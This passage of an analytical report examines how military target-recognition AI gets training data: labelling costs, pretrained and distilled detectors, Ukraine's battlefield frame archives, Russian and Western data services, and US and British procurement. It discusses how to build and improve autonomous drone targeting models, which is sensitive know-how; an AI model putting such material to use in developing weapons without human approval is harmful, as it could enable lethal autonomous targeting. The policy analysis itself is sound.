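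The cost figures don't include people checking the drafts. For *SAM 3* (2025), a model that outlines every object matching a short phrase, the developers used AI both to draft outlines and to check them. This produced roughly twice as much as a process that relied on people alone. In unfamiliar kinds of images, the checking software could still assess the quality of an outline, but it needed some human-labelled examples to detect missed objects. People also find missed objects harder to catch than bad outlines, because nothing on the screen draws attention to them.

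Draft labels from pretrained models save the least work on aerial images, where military labels are scarcest. In Griffin's test, YOLO-World was among the models that labelled web photographs well, with an F1 score of 78.5. In Tsourveloudis's aerial test, a detector of the same name scored 2.8. The two tests counted matches differently, but this can't explain such a large gap. A model that misses nearly every object from above will produce very poor draft labels for drone footage until somebody fine-tunes it on labelled aerial images.

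The shortage of people who can tell similar vehicles apart in a poor image has always been a bigger obstacle than drawing boxes, and large models are weak at the same task. It may help to split the work, with an analyst naming the vehicles in each image and the software locating them. In tests with rendered training pictures, Jeong and colleagues found that telling the software which classes appeared in each real image, without any boxes, gave much better detection than using real images with no labels.

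### From a large model to a small one

The speed and memory of an onboard chip limit which models a weapon can use, but the developer can run a far larger model on the ground. A common solution is to run this large model, the teacher, on a big collection of unlabelled images and train a small model, the student, to reproduce its outputs. The student then runs on the weapon without the teacher.

The teacher's scores can carry more information than an ordinary label. If the teacher gives a vehicle a 70 percent chance of being a T-72, 25 percent of being a T-62 and 5 percent of being a truck, the student also learns that the two tanks look alike. But the student also learns the teacher's mistakes, and it is too small to learn everything the teacher can do. Ranasinghe and colleagues suggest using vision-language models as teachers, since they consider these models hard to run in real time, but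 they did not test this.

Very small models can lose the benefit of pretraining. Muralidharan, Medeiros and colleagues (2025), in *Pretraining Helps When Capacity Allows*, shrank two families of image models until the smallest had about 17,000 weights in the part that extracts features. They trained detectors on labelled colour pictures, starting either from scratch or from weights pretrained on everyday photographs, and tested many of them on infrared images. Pretraining clearly helped the larger models. Below roughly 100,000 weights, its effect was erratic, and training from scratch sometimes worked better.

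The team also varied the number of labelled images. Several of the small pretrained models performed best after training on about half of the colour images, while the same models trained from scratch needed all of them to come close. Pretraining may therefore save labels even when it adds little accuracy to a small model. The smallest detector in Griffin's study has 2.6 million weights, well above the size at which pretraining's advantage disappeared, so this size limit matters mainly for the cheapest processors.

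### How well the best current models see

The vision-language models in the long-range test date from 2024 or earlier. Their successors are far more capable, but perception is still their weak point. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) gave 18 current models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic 544 questions that people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. Visual perception errors caused 73 percent of the wrong answers. Misjudged positions, directions or paths made up 31 percent of all wrong answers, and miscounted objects made up 23 percent. Partly hidden objects were another recurring cause. An AI model sorted the errors, and a second model found almost the same share of perception errors.

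The best models answered 96 to 98 percent of the questions correctly on a single try, so these errors were rare. They were more noticeable when Kelly and colleagues required a model to answer four versions of a question correctly, four times each. On the visual questions, the strongest model, GPT-6.2 Astra, met this standard for 90 percent of the groups of four, and the next eight models in the overall ranking met it for 62 to 82 percent. Letting a model reason for longer helped much less with pictures than with mathematics. For Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, going from low to high effort added 42 points in mathematics and 3 in vision. *HumanSightBench* (2026), which tested current models on 2,876 visual questions that people answer easily, also found consistent weaknesses.

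This is only indirect evidence about targeting. The 73 percent is a share of errors and depends on the mix of questions, more than half of which came with a picture. The researchers also chose questions that at least one model had already got wrong, so the error rates don't apply to ordinary images. The 18 models include small, fast ones that make many more mistakes than the leading ones.

The exam's tasks also differ from targeting. None of its questions involves finding a vehicle in drone video or distinguishing a T-62 from a T-72, and it didn't test specialised detectors, which developers fine-tune for one sensor and a short list of targets. Such a detector doesn't have to count mugs or read neon signs, so it may be more reliable at its narrow task than the exam results suggest. But it may also have to work with a grainy thermal image in which the target covers a few pixels, and a model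 that can't reliably judge positions in a clear photograph is unlikely to do better there.

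## How did the war in Ukraine produce training data, and who can use it?

Pretrained models need fewer labelled images, but someone still has to record the vehicles they are meant to recognise, and in peacetime an adversary keeps most of those out of view. Since Russia's full-scale invasion in February 2022, Ukrainian cameras have been able to record Russian tanks, guns and trucks in every season, often under nets or welded cages. By August 2026, Ukraine's defence ministry had five million labelled frames from the battlefield and was letting companies train AI models on them.

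### From road cameras to drones

Avengers, the ministry's target-recognition project, started in 2022 with video from road cameras. Fixed cameras are an easy place to start because they always show the same stretch of road from the same height, and an armoured column looks unlike the usual traffic. The team then moved on to drone footage, where the height, angle and background keep changing. By late 2024, Avengers was collecting video from drones and fixed cameras. The ministry had said that Avengers spotted 12,000 pieces of Russian equipment a week, according to *Ukraine collects vast war data trove to train AI models*, a Reuters story published by ThePrint.

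Volunteers helped label the footage, and the team wrote shared rules for them. Without these rules, one volunteer may draw the box around a tank's hull while another includes the cage welded to its turret. They may also disagree about whether to mark a truck when only its bonnet sticks out of a barn. The model is then trained on conflicting examples, and adding more labels of the same kind doesn't help much.

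Labellers also need a rule for wrecks, since a drone that attacks a burnt-out tank wastes its warhead. If they put wrecks in the same class as working vehicles, a model trained on their labels will mark both as targets. The photograph published with the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's March 2026 announcement, *Ukraine is the first country in the world to open real battlefield data*, shows four destroyed vehicles in a snowy field, each with a green targeting marker, though it may be only an illustration.

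The Avengers team also kept a separate validation set of labelled images for comparing versions of a model. Like any test images, these are useful only if they come from different flights from the training images.

The team trained small models for particular drones instead of one large model for all of them. The Ukrainian companies that CSIS studied also preferred small models, which they can retrain quickly when conditions at the front change. The companies took some of their training data from their own combat operations and some from social media videos. By about the end of 2024, military authorities were also selecting relevant parts of the ministry's data and letting companies train on them in a protected environment.

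### Why two million hours of video are not a dataset

The best-known Ukrainian video archive belongs to OCHI, a non-profit system that collects video from more than 15,000 drone crews. Its developers built it in 2022 to show commanders the video from all nearby crews on one screen. They began storing the video later, when they realised it could be a record of the war. By late 2024 the archive held two million hours, or 228 years, and was growing by five or six terabytes a day. OCHI's founder, Oleksandr Dmitriev, described the footage as material for training AI.

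Supervised training can't use the raw video directly because it has no labels to identify which frames show a tank. At 25 frames a second, two million hours contain 180 billion frames. If labellers looked at only one frame per second and drew one box in each, at the seven seconds per box that Griffin and colleagues assumed, the work would take 14 million hours, or a year's work for about 7,000 people. Drawing one box in each of the ministry's five million frames would take fewer than 10,000 hours, or a year's work for about five people.

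Most of the work is therefore choosing the frames. Somebody has to find the flights that show anything of interest, take a few different views from each and throw out the near-duplicates. It makes sense to have people identify the vehicles and draw boxes around them only after that. Software can do part of the sorting, but if it uses an existing recogniser to find vehicles, it will tend to skip the ones the recogniser misses.

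The content of such archives also depends on why crews were filming. Ukrainian crews have a strong reason to record their successes, as Eli Lehrer of the R Street Institute, an American think tank, describes in Techdirt's *What Ukraine's Battlefield Openness Can Teach Washington About AI Access* (2026). A crew uploads video of a strike, officials verify it, and the unit earns points that it can exchange for equipment, with the number depending on the type of target. The verified video is valuable to developers because a person has confirmed what the drone hit. This confirmation can serve as a label for the whole clip, but it doesn't mark where the target appears in the picture.

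However, strike videos leave out much of what a recognition model has to learn. They show targets that a crew had already found, often in the last seconds of a dive, when the vehicle fills the picture. A drone that searches for its own targets needs training images of distant vehicles half hidden by trees. It also needs many images of tractors, sheds and empty tree lines, so that it learns not to mistake them for targets.

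Another drawback of live feeds is that they show the picture after radio transmission to the ground, often compressed and broken up by interference, whereas software on the drone works with the picture before transmission. Training on the feeds and deploying on the drone therefore introduces a distribution shift, though a smaller one than training in simulation does. Kateryna Bondar, a fellow at CSIS, told Reuters that image quality matters as well as dataset size, because models learn to recognise targets by shape and colour.

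According to Lawfare, the United States also has a shortage of high-quality military data, even though its warships produce about 150 terabytes of raw sensor data a day, at least 25 times as much as OCHI was adding.

Unlabelled video is still useful for pretraining. In Inkawhich's radar experiment, pretraining on unlabelled images from the same dataset greatly raised accuracy when labels were scarce. OCHI's archive would serve the same purpose for drone cameras over Ukraine, since it has the right sensors, ground and vehicles. It is uncertain whether the gain would be as large for video, because the radar images were already cropped to one vehicle each and most drone video shows no vehicles. Dmitriev also wants models to learn tactics from the footage, such as the angles at which a weapon works best. That requires labels that record whether the attack succeeded, which is often easier to see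 than the exact type of vehicle.

### Five million labelled frames

Avengers Labs is the labelled collection that companies can use. The ministry opened it to Ukrainian defence companies around 10 August 2026, the date given in the OECD's *Ukraine Grants Defense Firms Access to AI Platform for Autonomous Military Drones* (2026). The team behind DELTA, Ukraine's battle-management system, built the platform, and most of its frames come from DELTA.

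The frames show tanks, artillery, air-defence systems, infantry and aerial targets, according to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Ukrainian defense companies to train their own AI models on the Avengers Labs platform*. The aerial targets include reconnaissance drones and the Shahed, an Iranian-designed attack drone that Russia launches in large numbers. The images came from thousands of daylight cameras and infrared sensors, so they cover both kinds of picture that a small drone is likely to use. The ministry keeps adding material and says it is virtually impossible for a private company to build a dataset of this size and quality. The ministry wants companies to sign up, but its claim is probably right, since few companies can get this much footage from an army.

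The five million frames amount to about 56 hours of video at 25 frames a second, far less than the five million videos that some news reports described. In March 2026, the ministry said that its millions of frames came from tens of thousands of combat flights, which works out at roughly 50 to 500 frames per flight. Frames from one flight tend to show the same vehicles on the same ground, so the number of distinct scenes is probably closer to the number of flights. Tens of thousands of scenes would still be far more than MSTAR or TNO's collection of web photographs offers.

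The ministry has already used the collection to train a detection system for DELTA. The system processes more than 100,000 drone video streams a month and detects 70 percent of enemy targets in real time. That figure measures recall, so it doesn't show how many of the objects the system marks are real targets.

Models trained on the collection have two main uses. In the first, an operator picks a target and the drone steers itself during the final approach. This target lock can work without labels, but a model that has learned what a tank looks like may find it again after smoke or a tree has hidden it. In the second, a drone flies to a set area, finds a target by itself and acts "in accordance with the mission logic". If that logic includes attacking without a person's approval, the drone is an autonomous weapon, and it depends on the labels throughout.

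A detector that processes 3,000 streams a day can also help produce the next round of training data. It marks vehicles, analysts correct the marks, and the corrected frames go into the collection. But the 30 percent it misses may also be left out of the new data. The detector is least likely to mark the most valuable training examples, such as a tank under a new type of cage. To avoid this gap, people have to search some of the video without the software.

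### Training without taking the data away

Ukraine's cabinet set the terms of access in Resolution No. 310, adopted in March 2026. Mykhailo Fedorov, then defence minister, presented it as an exchange in which companies train models on real combat data and Ukraine gets better autonomous systems sooner. Reuters' *Ukraine opens battlefield data access to allies' AI models* (2026) reports that foreign allies and companies had been asking for the data.

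A company that wants to join applies on a website, and officials check its background. Its owners and managers may not have ties to Russia, and the company may not own a business there, be under sanctions or operate in occupied territory. It then signs a licensing agreement. Training takes place inside the ministry's system. The company doesn't get a copy of the dataset, but it can load the finished model onto its drones.

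The Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA) reports that companies receive controlled access only to data selected for their needs. Ruslan Prylypko of Aerorozvidka, a volunteer group that helped to develop Ukraine's drone forces, gave CEPA the example of a company building an interceptor against Shahed drones. The company needs thousands of images of Shaheds from different angles, but has no use for pictures of trenches.

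*Ukraine is now the world's AI war lab* (Ritters, 2026), a film for the German broadcaster Deutsche Welle, describes the March opening as a portal that gives allies direct access to more than two million hours of drone footage. That doesn't fit the ministry's account of training "without direct access to sensitive databases". The number of hours and the daily growth match OCHI's archive, so the film may have merged two collections.

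The closed system protects the people in the footage and the crews who shot it. The ministry also anonymises the data and releases them only after a delay, as Livingstone (2026), in *Ukraine's deadly AI training platform for drone tech opens to UK companies*, reports for Defense News. Each of these precautions can make the data less useful:

- A developer who can't look through the frames freely will find it harder to work out why a model fails. If it keeps missing tanks in shadow, the cause may be that labellers missed them too, and somebody has to look at the pictures to notice.
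- If anonymising removes the place and time of a flight, the developer can't tell whether the test frames come from the same field as the training frames, and may overestimate the model.
- A delay hardly matters for the shape of a T-72, but it matters for the things that change fastest, such as cages, camouflage and new types of drone.

The ministry can reduce the first two problems itself by showing companies sample frames and splitting the data by flight before giving them access. The third results from the need to keep soldiers safe.

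The frames stay inside the closed system, but the company can sell a model trained on them elsewhere. After a sale, only the licence restricts how the model is used.

### A second platform for aerial targets

Ukraine runs another closed training platform, Brave1 Dataroom, which opened in January 2026, before Avengers Labs. Brave1 is the government's defence-technology cluster. *Ministry of Defence launches Brave1 Dataroom*, published by Ukraine's defence ministry, lists the partners as two ministries, the armed forces, a military intelligence research institute and the American company Palantir, whose software the platform uses.

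The Dataroom started with a narrower task, detecting and intercepting enemy drones. It holds visual and thermal images of aerial targets, especially Shaheds, taken in different weather, at different times of day and with different sensors. Developers must pass a security check before training and testing models there. More than 100 Ukrainian companies now have access, according to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Over 100 Ukrainian companies are already leveraging Brave1 Dataroom to train AI models*.

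Aerial targets are a sensible place to start. A Shahed has one basic shape and nearly always appears against sky or distant ground, with no trees to hide it, so a developer needs images of far fewer combinations of target, cover and background than for a tank. False alarms are also usually less harmful, though birds, friendly drones and civilian aircraft are exceptions.

### Britain gets access first

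Britain was the first foreign country to gain access to Avengers Labs. The two governments had agreed in June 2025 to share battlefield technology. According to ASDNews' *Front Line Drone Technology to Fuel UK – Ukraine Partnership* (2025), that deal was meant to feed Ukrainian data into British production lines so that firms could design and build drones faster. On 24 August 2026, President Volodymyr Zelensky and Prime Minister Andy Burnham signed the new agreement in Kyiv, which covers data for training AI.

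In return, Britain offers Ukraine the help of its universities, researchers and technology companies, according to the UK government's *New partnership set to see the UK and Ukraine develop battle winning technology*. Britain had also just allowed the manufacturer MBDA to release classified information about British parts of the SCALP cruise missile, so that Ukraine could assemble it locally. DroneXL (2026) treats this decision as part of the exchange. The British announcement mentions it alongside the data agreement but doesn't present it as something given in return for the data.

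One of the first pilot projects uses buried fibre-optic cables and AI to detect people approaching a military base, including, in the government's words, "protestors and hostile actors". It combines Ukrainian data with British technology, and the government suggests that airports, prisons and railways could use it later. Another project explores low-power AI chips for drones and robots. These first projects had little to do with finding tanks, and a defence source told Janes (2026) three days after the signing that Britain was still considering whether to use the data for decision support and target identification.

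By 25 September, the British defence ministry had invited up to a dozen companies to propose uses for the platform, especially technology that keeps working when communications are poor or satellite navigation is unavailable. British companies work under the same restrictions as Ukrainian ones. They can train their models, but *Ukraine is opening access to 5 million frames of real combat* (Mukhina, 2026) reports that the data don't leave Ukraine's protected system.

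A New York Times article on 12 November gave more details. *Ukraine Has Opened Five Million Frames From the Front to the West to Create AI Weapons* (2026), a Russian-language summary of the article on the Belarusian news site Charter 97, says that Ukraine asks for no money but wants licences to use the resulting technology in its own forces. Sputnik's Chinese service (2026), a Russian state outlet, also summarised the article, adding that about 30 Ukrainian companies were using the archive to develop AI weapons and that Kyiv was negotiating with other countries.

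This exchange makes sense for a country that needs weapons more than cash. Ukraine has the frames but limited capacity to turn them into products, and a licence gives it a share in what a better-funded company builds. Charter 97 also reports that the licences contain no human rights guarantees. A British company could therefore train a model on Ukrainian footage and sell it to a third country, subject to ordinary export controls and any resale terms in its contract.

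### The private trade

Private companies, as well as governments, supply training data from the war. *Half a Million Hours of Ukraine Drone Footage Added to AI Dataset* (Zavadska, 2026) reports that the American company Enabled Intelligence launched a dataset in June 2026 with more than 500,000 hours of drone footage from the war. The dataset is available to NATO and Ukrainian users. The company already works for the US government, and RBC-Ukraine puts its contract with the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency at up to $708 million.

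The company's chief executive, Peter Kant, said that the footage shows every kind of weather and terrain, as well as unpredictable situations "that a simulation can't replicate". Kant is selling the footage, but the tests with rendered pictures are consistent with his claim. Half a million hours come to 45 billion frames, but the figure doesn't show how many are labelled. According to UNITED24 Media, Kant listed intelligence gathering, attack, defence and the delivery of supplies to dangerous places as military uses. He also expects civilian buyers, such as companies that deliver parcels by drone.

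*Data from drones in Ukraine is fueling a new Wild West marketplace* (Alpert, 2026), an article in MIT Technology Review, describes this wider market. Alpert points out that each drone flight produces thousands of data points, including the operator's control inputs as well as images, which together show how a person and a machine reacted as the situation changed. War also produces many unusual situations that a company would struggle to stage on a test range, and data from them is useful for civilian products too.

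Combat data had commercial value before the war in Ukraine. Alpert notes that American drones over Syria and Yemen collected data that helped to develop semi-autonomous military equipment in the late 2010s. More organisations now have access to such data. Alpert counts more than 100 companies and the British government since January 2026, a total that probably combines users of the Dataroom and Avengers Labs.

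No authority regulates this trade. Alpert objects that nobody can trace the data once they have spread, that the people in the footage never agreed to its use, and that much of the profit may go to foreign companies instead of the country that fought the war. Tracing is hard because a model stores the effect of millions of frames in its weights, so a buyer can't tell from a finished product which footage it learned from. Alpert argues that a country fighting for its survival shouldn't have to write the rules alone, and that the governments and companies that benefit should help.

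Consent is harder to apply to war than Alpert's list suggests. No army asks enemy soldiers for permission to film them, and few people would expect it to. The lack of consent is a stronger objection for civilians who appear in drone video, and for soldiers whose deaths become training examples for a commercial product. Anonymising can protect their identities, but a system that recognises infantry still has to learn from images of people.

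### Russia's data service

Russia announced a similar service in October 2026. The defence ministry gives developers of unmanned systems access to processed video from combat flights, including those of small attack drones flown by video link, other multirotor drones and fixed-wing aircraft. Sputnik International's *Russia Turns Battlefield Footage Into Fuel for Training Military AI* (2026) quotes the ministry as saying the purpose is to train "military neural networks". More than 40 organisations had already joined.

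Militarnyi's *Russia Gives Drone Developers Access to a Large Video Dataset for AI Training*, a Ukrainian report on the announcement, adds that ministry specialists have developed a common "classifier". The word probably means an official list of categories, as it often does in Russian, rather than a trained model. Militarnyi says it is meant to let all developers work with the data to one standard. The Avengers team needed shared labelling rules for the same reason. If one company labels a vehicle "tank" and another labels it "armoured vehicle", nobody can combine their work without relabelling it.

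Developers also upload their results to the service, which checks that they are complete and in the right format. If these results include labels, each developer adds to the dataset for the others, and the ministry gets its video labelled by industry. These checks won't catch a truck labelled as a tank, so somebody also has to compare a sample of the labels with the video.

Russia had already developed a system, Mushtra-E, for retraining recognition models, which means updating them with examples of targets that have changed or that they used to get wrong. Retraining is far more useful with a steady supply of combat video, which the new service could provide to many developers at once.

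The Russian announcement includes no frame count or accuracy figures, so it's impossible to say whose data are better. But both armies have filmed the same war for years, and both have labelled combat footage.

### Who is left out?

The published sizes of these collections are hard to compare, because some count hours of video and others count labelled frames.

| Collection | Published size | Who can use it |
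|---|---|---|
| OCHI | 2 million hours by late 2024 | Ukrainian commanders; in late 2024 its founder was talking to foreign allies |
| Avengers Labs | 5 million labelled frames | About 30 Ukrainian companies; up to 12 British ones |
| Brave1 Dataroom | No total given | More than 100 Ukrainian companies |
| Enabled Intelligence | More than 500,000 hours | NATO and Ukrainian users |
| Russian defence ministry's service | No total given | More than 40 organisations |

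Most of the world's armed forces are not listed in the last column. A country that is neither a partner of Ukraine or NATO nor close to Russia has to rely on its own recordings, simulation and whatever it can find online. Western developers without access use satellite images, footage of terrain and mock-up targets, according to Euromaidan Press' *9,000 drones, terabytes a day*. Deborah Fairlamb, who invests in Ukrainian defence companies, told the outlet that Ukraine's real advantage is that it updates its data constantly.

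Outsiders can still collect and label thousands of the strike videos that both sides post on social media, perhaps using a large pretrained model to draft the bounding boxes. CSIS found that even Ukrainian companies train on these videos. The clips will be short, edited and heavily weighted towards successful strikes, with few long searches over empty ground. Still, TNO's tests with web photographs suggest that a modest public collection can be of some use, at least for targets seen close up.

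Independent researchers also lack access to the data. The ministries that own it publish accuracy figures, but nobody outside can repeat the tests on the same frames. By contrast, anyone can download the MSTAR radar images, so researchers were able to discover that networks were using the background in them.

### Does footage from one front work in another war?

How useful the Ukrainian data is to an army depends mostly on what equipment its next adversary uses. European armies are in the best position because they are preparing to face Russia. The Ukrainian frames show the vehicles they would expect to meet, already fitted with cages and camouflage, and much of the landscape would look similar.

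Iran designed the Shahed drone and uses it too, so a detector trained on Shaheds over Ukraine would be looking for much the same shape in the Middle East. More than 200 Ukrainian service personnel went there in 2026 to help defend allied states against Iranian air attacks, according to CEPA. They mainly brought experience, so their deployment doesn't test how well detectors trained in Ukraine work there. A thermal detector might have more trouble than a daylight one, because a warm drone stands out less against hot desert air than against a winter sky.

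Training data on ground vehicles will probably transfer less well, even when the vehicle types are the same. Many countries operate Soviet-designed tanks, but in deserts, jungles and cities that look very different from Ukrainian tree lines. In Shaya's radar tests, accuracy fell steeply when the same vehicle types appeared in unfamiliar scenes. Drone cameras may be less affected, and the Ukrainian frames cover far more scenes than Shaya's training images did, but a developer would still be wise to test the model on local footage.

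A different adversary may also change which vehicles count as targets. DELTA's detector looks for enemy targets in a war where the drone's location is a good clue to which side a detected tank belongs to. An army that fights alongside allies with T-72s, or in an area where both sides use the same trucks, can't rely on location as much.

The collection is least useful for recognising equipment that never appeared in Ukraine. The ministry's list of targets doesn't mention ships, for instance, so the collection offers little to a country preparing for a war at sea. For an unfamiliar type of tank, the frames could still be used for pretraining. A model trained on thousands of vehicles filmed from drones, half hidden and in bad light, has already learned much of what it needs, and a few dozen labelled images of the new tank might be enough to adapt it. This is extrapolated from the experiments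 with pretrained models, which used other sensors and targets.

CEPA notes that Russian crews often modify their vehicles, so footage goes out of date even in Ukraine. CSIS found that recognition models need continuous updates from the battlefield to stay accurate. A company that can't download the frames has to go back to the ministry each time it wants to retrain its model. Britain and any later partners will therefore depend on Ukraine's continued permission. Once the fighting stops, nobody will be collecting new combat frames.

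## What have armed forces paid for: labels, simulation or combat data?

Britain is exchanging licences and technical help for access to Ukraine's frames, so the deal has no published price. Other armed forces buy training data or the means of making it, and their contracts give a rough idea of what they think they lack. The largest published sum is for American labels. They have also bought simulated images and equipment to record real ones, but they seldom publish the prices.

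### The largest labelling contract

The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which analyses satellite and aerial images for the US government, took over Project Maven from the Defense Department in 2022. In July 2024 it gave the labelling company Scale AI a one-year, $24 million contract to label images for Maven, according to NGA's *Contract Announcements*. This was a bridge contract, which keeps a service running until a longer contract is in place.

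NGA invited bids for the longer one, Sequoia, in September 2024 and a year later awarded the contract to Enabled Intelligence, which has since launched the dataset of Ukrainian drone footage. The contract is worth up to $708.3 million, about ten times the price Allen gave for the whole of Project Maven in 2017. Breaking Defense's *Startup Enabled Intelligence nabs NGA’s $708 million AI training contract* reports that NGA officials describe Sequoia as the US government's largest AI labelling project so far.

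A ceiling is the most the government can order, and actual spending may be far lower. Washington Technology's *Enabled Intelligence books $708M data labeling contract* (2025) reports that Sequoia runs for three years and that NGA can then extend it once, for four more. If NGA used the full amount over seven years, it would spend about $101 million a year, four times the rate of the bridge contract. NGA's list of awards gives no total for the orders placed so far. Some of the money will go to language software and office automation, which NGA (2024) included in the contract, rather than to pictures of targets.

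Sequoia is now in its second year. In August 2026 Enabled Intelligence hired a subcontractor, Seekr, to build AI agents that speed up labelling and checking. *Enabled Intelligence, Seekr Expand AI Data Labeling for NGA* (Edwards, 2026) gives the company's accuracy standard as 95 percent. If that means the share of labels that are correct, a million labels would contain 50,000 errors. By the end of October Enabled Intelligence had 150 employees in Virginia, according to a county agency's announcement carried by Newsroom America. That is a small workforce for $100 million a year, but partners such as BAE Systems share the work, so we can't tell from the headcount how much NGA has ordered.

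Judging by the price of the bridge contract, NGA is probably paying for much more than drawing boxes. $24 million would buy around 650 million boxes at the commercial rate in the study by Griffin and colleagues, which is less than four cents per object. NGA almost certainly got far fewer, because it needs people with security clearances who can tell one type of vehicle from another, and others to check their work. The number of labels has not been published, so nobody outside the agency can calculate what each one cost.

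NGA's labelled images also come mainly from satellites and aircraft, and they train software that helps analysts. They show that the US government is willing to pay heavily for labelled military images, but a small attack drone would need images taken from much lower altitudes.

### Simulated targets

In June 2021, the US Air Force hired the consulting firm Booz Allen to produce simulated radar images of particular ground vehicles and train a recogniser. Booz Allen's *Automating Radar Target Recognition with Simulated Data* describes a five-month project in which the team made 120 images of each vehicle type, one for every three degrees around it, and added real images from MSTAR. The company says the recogniser identified five vehicle types with more than 90 percent accuracy.

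The account omits how many real images the team used in training and which images it used for the final test. If the test images also came from MSTAR, the recogniser could have relied partly on the background, as Shaya's networks did. The French experiments with MOCEM and Salsa are better evidence for simulation because they used no measured images in training. Booz Allen calls its work a proof of concept.

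In August 2021 the U.S. Army C5ISR Center (2021), which develops sensors and command systems, also asked companies how good synthetic data had become for training aided target recognition, software that points out possible targets to a soldier, who then decides what to do about them. The centre was only asking for information and bought nothing at that stage. It has since been extending its work on aided recognition from ground vehicles to small drones, according to the U.S. Army's *C5ISR Center research connects aided target recognition with small UAS*.

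In the best-known purchase of synthetic images for aided recognition, the Air Force's innovation arm, AFWERX, hired Applied Intuition, a Californian maker of vehicle simulation software, in September 2023. *Synthetic Data to be Delivered for Aided Target Recognition* (Wylie, 2023) reports that the company was to supply labelled synthetic data for an algorithm that identifies and tracks an adversary's equipment. AFWERX gave it another contract in August 2024 to find out how the Air Force could best use such data. In the company's announcement (Applied Intuition, 2024), the officer in charge, Lieutenant Colonel Josh Fehd, said the service expected to better understand the capabilities and limitations of synthetic data. Nearly a year after its first order, the Air Force was still paying to learn how well the method worked. Neither announcement includes a price or an accuracy figure.

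According to Applied Intuition, another AFWERX contract paid for tools to produce synthetic data faster, because creating many rare scenarios and vehicles is often slow manual work. Defense and Munitions' *US Army contracts Duality AI for development of AI-based anti-drone system* reports that the Army team developing the XM30, a new infantry fighting vehicle, hired Duality AI to simulate sensor images for training software that detects hostile drones.

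### A buyer with data for some targets and none for others

On 2 June 2026 US Special Operations Command announced that it wanted a tool that its own staff could use, without the supplier's help, to generate labelled colour and infrared video. DefenseScoop's *SOCOM seeks ‘self-service’ synthetic data generation platform to boost drones’ computer vision* (2026) says the command planned to choose one company in October, after several rounds of tests. The only payment mentioned for those rounds was a small stipend.

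SOFWERX's *Synthetic Data Generation for Computer Vision (CV) Model Development*, the command's official statement of its needs, says that collecting images by hand is expensive and misses rare events, contested areas and secret "threat signatures" (how an adversary's equipment looks to a sensor). The programme focused on the sea and coasts, where real images are hard to get and waves and glare can cause false detections.

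Companies put 76 questions to the programme six days after the announcement, and SOFWERX's *PEO-SDA* (2026) records the answers. One company asked what mix of synthetic and real images the command had in mind. The programme replied that it depended on the object, since some had "rich and diverse training datasets" and others had very little data or none. Another company asked whether a lack of training data was causing the current detection problems. The programme did not confirm this, but said it wanted to improve its models with more data, particularly for unusual cases and conditions that existing images covered poorly.

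In these answers a buyer is describing its own data, so they are better evidence than a supplier's claim that data are scarce. They also fit the experiments with rendered images, which helped most when a developer had few real ones. The command planned to judge the tools partly by training recognition models on their output, which is a more useful test than checking whether the images look real.

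Seven months earlier, the same programme had looked for recognition software. It received 100 submissions and invited 12 companies to present, according to SOFWERX's *Computer Vision Inference Engine and Model Training for Unmanned Systems Assessment Event* (2025). The order of the two searches suggests that software was easier to find than suitable data, though the command may have planned to buy them in that order.

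The US Navy has paid to record real data instead. In March 2026 Applied Intuition (2026) announced that it had delivered the Navy's Data Edge Collection Kit, which gathers data in the field for developing autonomous systems. A navy that operates its own boats and drones can fill many gaps in its training data this way, but the kit records only what those vehicles encounter.

### Project Linchpin

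Project Linchpin is the US Army's main programme for supplying AI models. Its product lead, Bharat Patel, said it covered "all the boring parts of AI", meaning infrastructure, standards, governance and process (DefenseScoop, 2024). The first user was to be TITAN, a ground station that collects sensor data and relays targets.

The early sums were modest. In September 2023 Booz Allen and the software company Red Hat won contracts worth a combined $2 million (DefenseScoop, *Army awards contracts for first AI program of record*, 2023). The contracts paid for research into keeping models and data traceable and replaceable, and included no labelled images. *Accelerating the Army’s AI Strategy* (U.S. Army) describes a contest for small businesses with a Linchpin topic, whose winners could apply for contracts of up to $2 million. In September 2025 the Army named six winners of another contest, which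 Linchpin helped organise, for software that checks training data automatically or extends it (Hepburn, *Army selects six winners in xTech AI Grand Challenge competition*, 2025).

This spending addresses a different shortage from the one simulation is meant to relieve. European Security & Defence's *The Pentagon’s new Project Linchpin* (2025) quotes Alan Shark of George Mason University, who said the Army's sensor data had long been "siloed, unlabeled, or 'dirty'". An army in that position has plenty of recordings but can't readily train models on them. Common rules for labelling and storage could make some of them usable without new flights.

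Colonel Chris Anderson, who manages the Army's data and AI projects, described the same archive as an asset in December 2025. According to Heininger (2025), in *Army teams with industry to refine AI potential supporting command and control*, Anderson said that only the Army could offer companies "our data and access to warfighters". The recordings can be untidy and still be an asset, since nobody else holds them. Ukraine's ministry makes a similar offer with Avengers Labs, but it labelled the frames first.

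Linchpin may no longer exist under that name. In October 2025 Brigadier General Kevin Chaney said the Army would probably rename it and fold it into its next-generation command network, though he didn't expect the Army to give up the work itself (Minadeo, 2025, *Project Linchpin undergoing revamp, name change to match NGC2 advances*). The Army has also set up Project ARIA, one of whose first three tasks is delivering AI models to units in the field (Song, 2026, *Army leaders seeking new nominations for AI-enabled solutions through Project ARIA*). None of these accounts covers how accurately any model supplied through Linchpin recognises targets.

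### Britain

Britain's closest equivalent is ANVIL, a computer-vision system that helps drones find and identify targets. The Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl), the defence ministry's research agency, developed it with the British Army. Dstl's *Developing drone technology for future warfare* describes it as the first system of its kind in which soldiers lead the development of its models. ANVIL can adapt to new targets and changed conditions within 24 hours. Three Army units are receiving it.

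If a model updated in a day works well, labelling is a small obstacle for any target that soldiers can film. But Dstl doesn't give the model's accuracy, the number of images or the price. Soldiers would also have to see a new target before they could label it, which is easier during a war than before one.

Project VANAHEIM, described on the same Dstl page, is a British and American series of trials in which light infantry try out equipment against hostile drones. Thirteen suppliers worked with Dstl, and the trials took place in Germany and Poland in summer 2025. The armies were paying to learn which equipment works, not for training data.

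In February 2026, as part of the Software Defined Swarms programme, Dstl hired a group of companies led by Applied Intuition UK to build a test bed for drone swarms launched from the ground. It will combine simulation with live flights to test how the drones behave together (Macey, 2026, *Applied Intuition UK to Lead Dstl Consortium for Advanced Drone Swarm Development*). The simulator has to model flight and coordination accurately, but may not need realistic pictures of enemy vehicles. The contract is therefore weak evidence that Britain lacks target images. Britain's agreement with Ukraine is stronger evidence, because Britain bargained for the images themselves.

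### What the published prices cover

| Purchase | Buyer and date | Published sum | Published result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated radar images | US Air Force, June 2021 | None | Over 90% on five types, using some real images |
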